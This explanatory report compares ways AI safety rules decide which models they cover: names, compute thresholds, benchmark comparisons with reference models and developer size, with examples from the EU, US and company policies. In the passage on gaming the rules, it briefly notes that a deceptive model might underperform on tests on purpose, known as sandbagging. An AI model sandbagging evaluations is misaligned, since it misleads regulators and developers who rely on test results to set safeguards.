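# Comparing Language Models to Decide Which Safety Rules Apply

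## Why a safety rule may depend on how two models compare

Many AI safety rules apply only to the most capable models. They may require a developer to test such a model for dangerous abilities, protect its files from theft or report to a government. The rules mostly concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each time a developer finishes a new one, someone has to decide whether it is capable enough for the rules to apply. One way to decide is to compare it with a model whose abilities people already know, called the reference model.

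*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a separate category for the most advanced AI systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. They have not settled on a term for it. A 2023 US executive order used "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Researchers and companies usually say "frontier model", which ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its day, though in a law it has whatever meaning that law gives it.

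Governments also make the decision without publishing a threshold. In June 2026 OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, according to a company announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, complains that the administration was regularly holding back frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

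With a published threshold, developers can at least tell whether they are above or below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. US banking law, for example, gives more scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Risk does not jump at $250 billion, and any threshold will misclassify some cases. Thresholds are difficult to set for AI because people disagree about which quantity to use.

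### How developers make and test a language model

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of setting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in a collection that includes much of the internet, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to favour outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

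Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a processor many developers have used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and ten thousand would take about a year to reach 10^26, the usual American threshold.

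Until 2024 almost all training compute went into pretraining. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the typical ratio of pretraining to post-training at 100 to 1. Developers then found ways to use much more RL effectively, and produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining tenfold and still get the same performance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers thought post-training took 10 to 20 percent of the total. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to think, so some of their capability depends on computing done after training, which no count of training compute includes.

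Testers measure what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. They run it inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget they allow it. The harness can greatly affect the scores. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in June 2026 that its earlier models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with many helpful tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. A comparison that gave the tools only to the older model would have understated the gap between the two. Heim and Koessler also note that slight changes in a prompt's wording can produce large differences in a model's output.

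The way a developer releases a model determines who can run such tests. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and test it for as long as they like. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-4, keeps the weights, and outsiders send the model questions over the internet. Google never released its model Gopher.

### Four ways to draw the line

A rule can name a model or a generation of models, for example "GPT-4 and its successors". It can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. It can set a score, so that any model that does as well as the reference model on certain tests falls under the rule. Or it can go by the size of the developer, in revenue, staff or spending. (*The California Report* has no category for names but adds one for impact, such as the number of users, which nobody can measure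 until the model is in use.)

The same model can fall above one of these lines and below another. Suppose a company called Heron finishes a model, Heron 2. A regulator wants to require a hacking test before release for every model as capable as Atlas 4, a well-known model from another company. The regulator considers four wordings of the rule.

| The rule covers | Facts about Heron 2 | Does the rule apply? |
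|---|---|---|
| Atlas 4 and later versions | It comes from another company under another name | No |
| Models with more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Pretraining and RL took 8 × 10^25 FLOP; a larger model spent another 4 × 10^25 writing practice text for it | Only if the practice text counts |
| Models that at least equal Atlas 4 on a hacking benchmark | It scores 71 percent and Atlas 4 scores 64, in the same harness | Yes |
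| Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Heron took in $300 million last year and expects $900 million this year | Not until January |

The details are realistic. The revenue figure comes from California's current law, as given on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several open questions about compute thresholds, including whether to count the compute used to generate machine-written training data, and whether to count a stretch of training twice when a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.

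### Four tests of a good line

Heim and Koessler list six features that make a measure useful to a regulator, and *The California Report* discusses three practical considerations that overlap with them. Most of these concern whether the measure tracks danger, whether anyone can know it before training or release, whether an outsider can check it, and whether a developer can game it.

Of the four, measured capability is the most closely related to danger. Training compute is related less directly. More compute tends to lower a model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting unseen text), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small reasoning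 model that OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but they think its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. A rule based on capability scores would have covered it. But these scores don't measure danger either, because the harm a skill can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

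Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules based on the developer's size because much of the danger lies in how a firm behaves, including its security, its watch for insiders who might sabotage or steal, and the way it combines several models, any one of which might be harmless alone. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. *The California Report* is sceptical of general size measures and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by headcount. Spending on AI is a better measure than headcount, but it still misses a cheap model that has caught up with last year's frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the expected lag before frontier capabilities become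 widely available at less than a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread in this way. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which sets a revenue threshold, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk.

Compute has a clear timing advantage over capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Developers make this estimate anyway in order to budget. Revenue and spending plans also exist in advance. Capability can't be scored until there is a model to test, which is too late for a duty that applies during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft. Regulators have been able to get around this by predicting a model's abilities from the scale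 of its pretraining. Caputo (2025) describes how this worked and sees increasing evidence that it is ceasing to work.

The two main sources disagree about whether outsiders can check compute or capability more easily. Heim and Koessler hold that compute is much easier to verify, because a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model, while capability tests take expertise that regulators may lack. According to *The California Report*, outsiders can repeat an evaluation, whereas checking compute may require someone to monitor the developer's machines. The disagreement is mostly about who the outsider is. A cloud provider can measure the compute used in a training run. A university laboratory can't do that, but it can run a benchmark on any model it can download or rent. If the developer owns its data centres, there may be no cloud provider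 to ask, and everyone else has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose, which is often only part of what a fair comparison needs. Letting developers decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them is worse still. *The California Report* describes an earlier AI rule in New York that did this, and predicts that such a design will lead to "widespread null compliance", in which companies disclose nothing and nobody can tell whether they are breaking the rule or fall outside it.

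The easiest way to game a safety rule is to rename the model, which works against any rule that identifies models by name. Compute is harder to manipulate, because a developer that uses less of it with the same training methods gets a worse model. The main weakness is in how compute is counted, since a developer can choose the interpretation that keeps it just below the threshold. Capability scores are easier to manipulate, since a company can pick the tests or build a model that does badly on them despite having the underlying skill. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and a deceptive model might do it without its developer's knowledge. A large firm might also split its spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect little trouble from this, since courts already know how to deal with such arrangements and there are few frontier firms to watch.

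No line passes all four tests. Heim and Koessler would match each duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. Compute, which is crude but available early and cheap to measure, should decide who has to notify the regulator and run evaluations, and the results of those evaluations should decide which safeguards the model needs. *The California Report* would likewise use compute only as a first filter, if at all, and never alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says compute should not settle high-stakes decisions about whether a risky activity may go ahead. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the rules on the firm instead, while LawAI, in a 2025 commentary, prefers compute together with other measures for now. Heim and Koessler's approach looks right as long as the compute filter lets few dangerous models through, but o1-mini is a reason to doubt that it does.

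### Version names

Some rules have used a model's name to decide whether it is covered, though none of these papers proposes doing so. A developer picks a name such as GPT-5 or Claude 4 for a product it wants to sell, and no standard ties the number in the name to an amount of compute or a test score.

For a while, OpenAI's version numbers gave some indication of how much compute a model took to train. By Epoch AI's estimate, each whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt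 at "GPT-5". If so, OpenAI decided which model to call GPT-5 only after seeing how the first one turned out. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes GPT-5 as a product release made up of a family of models and a router that picks one of them for each question.

Since then, a single version number has come to cover even more. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three models numbered 5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, and described Terra, the middle one, as competitive with the older GPT-5.5. For the GPT-6 series, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for Astra and $0.10 for Luna. Price is a poor guide to compute, but a hundredfold gap suggests that OpenAI does not consider the two models equal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised a model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. A rule for "GPT-6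 and later" would have covered GPT-6 Luna as well as Astra, and would have missed any rival's model as strong as Astra.

Expectations also influence the choice of version number. In *Notes on GPT-5.6 "Sol"*, the software engineer Addy Osmani interpreted the number 5.6 as deliberate, because a "6.0" that behaved like the previous generation would have damaged trust in OpenAI.

One model can also have two names. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted. When Anthropic's filters caught a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. An outsider testing Fable 5's hacking skills through the public service would therefore have measured Opus 4.8 much of the time. A rule that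 listed only Fable 5 would also have left out Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

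## Laws and pledges that set a line by model name, compute or "the most advanced models"

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export either Fable or Mythos. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later the department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It then lifted all the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

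Naming models worked in this order because the government already knew which models worried it, had only one company to write to, and did not have to compare the models with anything. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so officials had to ask OpenAI separately to limit that release. Names are much harder to use in a rule that covers every model stronger than the named one. Two well-known texts from 2023 use names in this way.

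### Names and "the frontier" in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter had no legal force, but its signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable".

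That would have been hard to arrange, because nobody can test a model before its developer has trained it. The signatories may have meant planned compute, since they quoted an OpenAI statement about limiting the growth of compute for new models. But they did not define "powerful", and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including security testing before release. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies the model-specific commitments only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its example is any model more powerful than all those already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and,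 for images, DALL-E 2. Since a new model had to be more powerful than all of them, GPT-4 was in effect the threshold for text models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, treat the phrase about the industry frontier as the pledge's definition of a frontier model.

The word "current" is ambiguous, and the phrase "any currently released models" doesn't settle its meaning. It could refer to July 2023, in which case the list is fixed and the pledge now covers a very large number of models, many of them unremarkable. If it instead refers to the day a company releases its model, the pledge covers only models that set a new record, and a company that always came a close second would never have to test anything under it.

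Even on the fixed reading, the commitments don't cover a model exactly as good as GPT-4. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed this out within days, and added that narrower systems also seemed to be exempt, however dangerous they might be in their own field. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for making the comparison. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. European and Californian laws have since come into force, but it isn't clear whether they count.

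In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They saw the most serious risks in general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and in some narrow systems that could cause similar harm. This wording includes models that only match the most advanced ones, which the White House wording leaves out. The signatories did not need to define "today" because the declaration states a shared concern and puts no duty on any developer.

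In 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* still defined frontier models in almost the same words, and called the term "a moving relative benchmark". By then the phrase referred to a different set of models from the one the governments had in mind at Bletchley.

### Is a small, later model "more powerful than GPT-4"?

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary company from the previous section, finished a small model called Heron Mini in March 2025. Training it took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4. Testers run both models on ten benchmarks. Heron Mini scores 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on each of eight benchmarks, including coding and mathematics. It scores 20 points lower on each of the other two, which test obscure facts and less common languages.

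Heron Mini is clearly the less powerful model by training compute, but it wins eight of the ten benchmarks. Its average score is slightly lower, since (8 × 4 − 2 × 20) / 10 = −0.8 points. A regulator who cares mainly about hacking might look only at the coding results, where Heron Mini wins. The word "overall" in the White House text suggests some kind of average but doesn't specify which tests to include or how much each one counts. If the testers dropped the benchmark on less common languages, Heron Mini would have the higher average, by (8 × 4 − 20) / 9 ≈ 1.3 points.

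The result also depends on which version of GPT-4 is tested. OpenAI kept releasing new versions under the GPT-4 name into 2024, and Heron Mini might beat the version from March 2023 but lose to a later one. The pause letter came out before any later version existed, so its signatories presumably meant the first. But a rule that used the same words in 2025 would need to specify a version, and someone would need to keep that version available for testing.

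Whether a rule applies also depends on the date of the decision. Before training, Heron would have had only a plan for a small model and good reason to think that the pause did not apply to it. A few months later, it would have had a model that won eight of ten tests. Under the White House pledge, Heron Mini could count as a frontier model if the frontier is that of July 2023 and "overall" means most tests. It could not if the frontier is that of March 2025, because several companies had released much stronger models by then.

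A lawyer could fix most of this by specifying the version, the tests, the weights and the date. The rule would then be a capability threshold with GPT-4's scores as the pass mark, and it would no longer need the model's name.

### Compute lines in the United States

A compute threshold avoids the argument over what "powerful" means. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, anyone who used, or planned to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own, which it was to keep up to date.

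The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by whether it could do well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping to design biological weapons. Neither this definition nor the compute threshold of 10^26 operations depended on another company's model. But the threshold was about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and probably no model had reached it when Biden signed the order, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished its permanent rule.

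California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish certain facts about it upon release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

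This law defines a frontier model only by the amount of compute used to train it. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 will still count as a frontier model in 2035, when it may be obsolete. The best model in the world would not count if it had been trained with only 9 × 10^25. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

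New York and Illinois also have frontier laws. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had an unusual second test, which covered some models made by distillation, meaning training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model was covered if the larger one was a frontier model and the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing for the distillation. Heron Mini would have been covered if Heron had spent that much to distill it from a frontier model, whatever its own scores or compute. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments, including the revenue test, that brought it close to California's law.

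| Text | Where the line is | Who first applies it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological sequence models) | The developer | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |

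In all three, the developer does the first count from its own records. A state that suspects an undercount has to obtain those records or make its own estimate.

### The EU's AI Act uses both a comparison and a number

The EU's legislators combined the two approaches. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", usually its developer, has extra duties to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. A model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...".

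This puts the Bletchley comparison into a binding law and adds the word "recorded", which suggests documented results. Article 51, as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It doesn't name the benchmarks or the most advanced models, but it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is half the estimate for GPT-4 and a tenth of the American figure, so GPT-4 would have been above the European line and below the American one.

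Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it, so the notice can be due while the model is still in training. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute, for example by submitting benchmark results far below those of the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category.

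The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It should consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. The criteria also cover reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent impact as well as for equivalent capabilities, so Heron Mini might qualify by being popular, which has little to do with its rank.

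This is the most complete of the published schemes. Developers can check a number in advance and contest the result, and the regulator can include a strong model that used little compute. A designated provider can also ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, but no earlier than six months after the decision.

The weak point is that the comparison with "the most advanced" models and the 10^25 compute threshold increasingly pick out different models. When legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, few models had passed the threshold, and those few were roughly the most advanced ones. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that companies were expected to take tens of models past it within months. Article 3(64) does not give a date for the comparison. If "the most advanced" means the leaders at the time of the decision, most of those models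 won't have high-impact capabilities, and their providers would have to rebut the presumption for each one. If it means the leaders of 2024, when the Act became law, nearly all of those models will have high-impact capabilities, and so will many models below the threshold.

The Commission could realign the two by changing the number. Article 51 lets it do so by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by 9 April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July. The Commission's original proposal for that law did not change the 10^25 figure, which still appears to be the threshold in late 2026. The rules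 for these models became enforceable in August.

Keeping the current threshold lets providers rely on it when planning a training run, and a low threshold errs on the side of asking too many companies to notify. But the Commission also receives notices about models that are nowhere near the frontier, and its staff have to spend time on them. Raising the threshold would reduce that work but leave out more models like Heron Mini, unless the Commission made greater use of its power to designate them.

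### An export rule that moved with the best open-weight model

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. The line was again 10^26 training operations. Open-weight models were exempt because anybody could already download them. The rule also used a different kind of reference model, the best open-weight model, and exempted closed models that were less powerful, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

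The reason for the exemption was that a licence requirement achieves little if the foreign buyer can download a better model for free. The exemption also expands automatically to cover more closed models each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year. On that estimate, many closed models would have been exempt about a year after reaching the frontier.

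This was a sensible choice of reference for a relative rule, because outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves and keep a copy for later. They can therefore check at least that half of the comparison, which they could never do with GPT-4. The closed model's results would usually have had to come from the exporter, who had an interest in a low score. The exporter would also have had to decide which open-weight model was best, and a company thinking of exporting a strong coding model could have got a favorable answer by choosing tests of general knowledge.

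One developer's release could also have changed another developer's duties. If Meta or DeepSeek had released a very strong open-weight model, a rival's closed model that had needed a licence might no longer have needed one. That is the right result if the aim is to keep capabilities from spreading, but it would be a poor basis for a duty to test for accidents, because a closed model is no less likely to malfunction after someone else publishes a better one.

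This was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it.

### A secret threshold and an accord without one

The Trump administration returned to the question after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models those are after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,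 Early Government Access* (2026).

In principle, this answers several complaints about the 2023 texts. It measures a particular dangerous ability instead of "overall" power, and it lets one named official with access to expert testers decide. Heron Mini's weakness in less common languages would not matter. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at biology could stay below the line.

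Outsiders can't check any of this, because the public has not seen the terms of the resulting framework, which companies agreed to in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered or what the thresholds were. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of covered models as an unanswered question. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer that has them can train a model to pass or to fail. The case for keeping the threshold secret is much weaker, since a small laboratory that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the NSA is likely to contact it.

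The framework is officially voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, because the export order against Anthropic, issued ten days after the president signed the framework, showed other developers what might happen to them. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is consistent with this argument. If the think tank is right, the secrecy matters more, because companies would in effect have a legal duty whose scope they can't look up.

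On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading about the accord's scope, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is for companies "training and deploying frontier models" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These companies should monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

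Mascellino's account of the two-page text mentions no compute figure, benchmark or reference model, so in practice the accord covers whatever each signatory regards as its own frontier models. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. OpenAI could reasonably count GPT-6 Astra and leave out the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, or count both, and neither choice would breach the accord as Mascellino describes it.

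The accord has one clear boundary, its list of signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft joined the 2023 pledge but are not on this list, so the accord does not cover their models, however capable. In early December the six signatories agreed that each would hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Before starting, the auditors will have to ask each company which of its models to audit.

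## Rules that let a model inherit the assessment of a reference model

In most of the laws and pledges described so far, the comparison decides whether a developer has any duties. Other rules use a comparison to decide how much work a new model needs. If a company has assessed one model in depth and found the risks acceptable, it may be able to do less for a second model that is weaker or similar. The EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's safety policy both allow this, in different ways.

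### The EU clause on "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), normally requires a company that signs the Code to fully assess each new model with systemic risk before release. The company identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they are not. Appendix 2 lets it skip parts of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

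The company makes the comparison separately for each risk. Every signatory has to consider at least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model can therefore inherit the assessment for one of these risks and still need a full assessment of its own for another.

A reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the Commission's AI Office must have received the report. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This exception becomes less useful over time, because a new model can rely on it only by performing no better than one from mid-2025. In both cases the company must know the reference model well, including its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other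 good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that a company knows its own models this well. It presumes the same about a rival's model only if the company has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights, so in practice the reference will nearly always be one of the company's own models.

The new model then has to pass three tests. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, all the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight" (quick-to-run) benchmarks must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing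 information, but does not specify how wide.

The word "all" makes this much stricter than the White House pledge's "overall more powerful". Heron Mini, the imaginary model, had a slightly lower average than GPT-4 but beat it on eight of ten benchmarks. It could not use GPT-4 as its reference if any of those eight benchmarks bore on the risk, unless Heron could argue, as the Code permits, that a 4-point gain was too minor to matter. The comparison must also be with one particular version of GPT-4, because "model" in such comparisons means a single version, according to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

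A model that passes gets these exemptions:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Independent evaluators test for the risk | Not required for that risk |
| Outside testing after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| New report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model passes for every risk the company identified |
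| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The company must still run its own tests, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report before release. In that report, the company must explain why both models qualify and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use the report to check the comparison, but the public may never learn about it.

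Suppose Heron has fully assessed Heron 2 and wants to sell a cheaper version, Heron 2 Lite, with the same safeguards. Lite scores 66 percent on the hacking benchmark, against 71 for Heron 2, and does worse on every biology test. But it scores 5 points higher on a test of persuasion. Heron can probably skip the outside testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would have trouble skipping it for manipulation.

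Siméon Campos describes nearly the same case in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models) at the same time, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two. The company then has very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku, and most of its effort goes into Opus.

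This also makes it less of a problem that the AI Act's compute threshold covers so many models. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. But the clause mainly helps companies that already have an assessed model. A newcomer whose first large model is two years behind the frontier usually has no reference model, so it has to do the full assessment.

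If the reference model loses its status, for example because a serious incident shows that its risks were not acceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the parts it skipped. The second model can stay on the market with the exemptions during that time. But the company must act sooner if it has grounds to think the second model's own risks are no longer acceptable.

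The Code also has a comparison that works like the exemption in the American export rule. A company does not have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is inferior to at least one open-weight model. Here the reference can be anybody's model, and the Code does not specify which tests show that a model is inferior.

### Comparison tests in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sorts the company's safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds protection against most non-state groups that try to steal the model's weights, and against persistent attempts to misuse the model for weapons. Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment to decide which level a model needed, but only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way.

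Anthropic classed a model as notably more capable than the reference model if it had at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), measured with automated tests in dangerous fields, or if it had six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though a designated officer could order it anyway.

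The best part of this rule was its choice of reference, the last model that Anthropic assessed in full. If each new model doubles effective compute, the second one after that reference has 2 × 2 = 4 times its effective compute, so it gets its own assessment. If the rule had compared each model with its predecessor, the ratio would always have been two, and no model would have reached the threshold of four.

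The same policy used a stricter ratio of 1 to decide when to pause pretraining. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security but could not yet provide that security, it would pause the pretraining of any other model that reached the first model's effective compute.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has no fourfold trigger. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly released models, and may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy gives no number for "significantly".

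Outsiders lost less from this change than it might seem, since only Anthropic could measure its models' effective compute anyway. The regular reports also keep a time limit in place. However, the reference now changes more easily, because a model becomes part of the comparison once it has been analyzed in a system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model. A series of small improvements, each with its own short analysis, might therefore never trigger anything before the next risk report.

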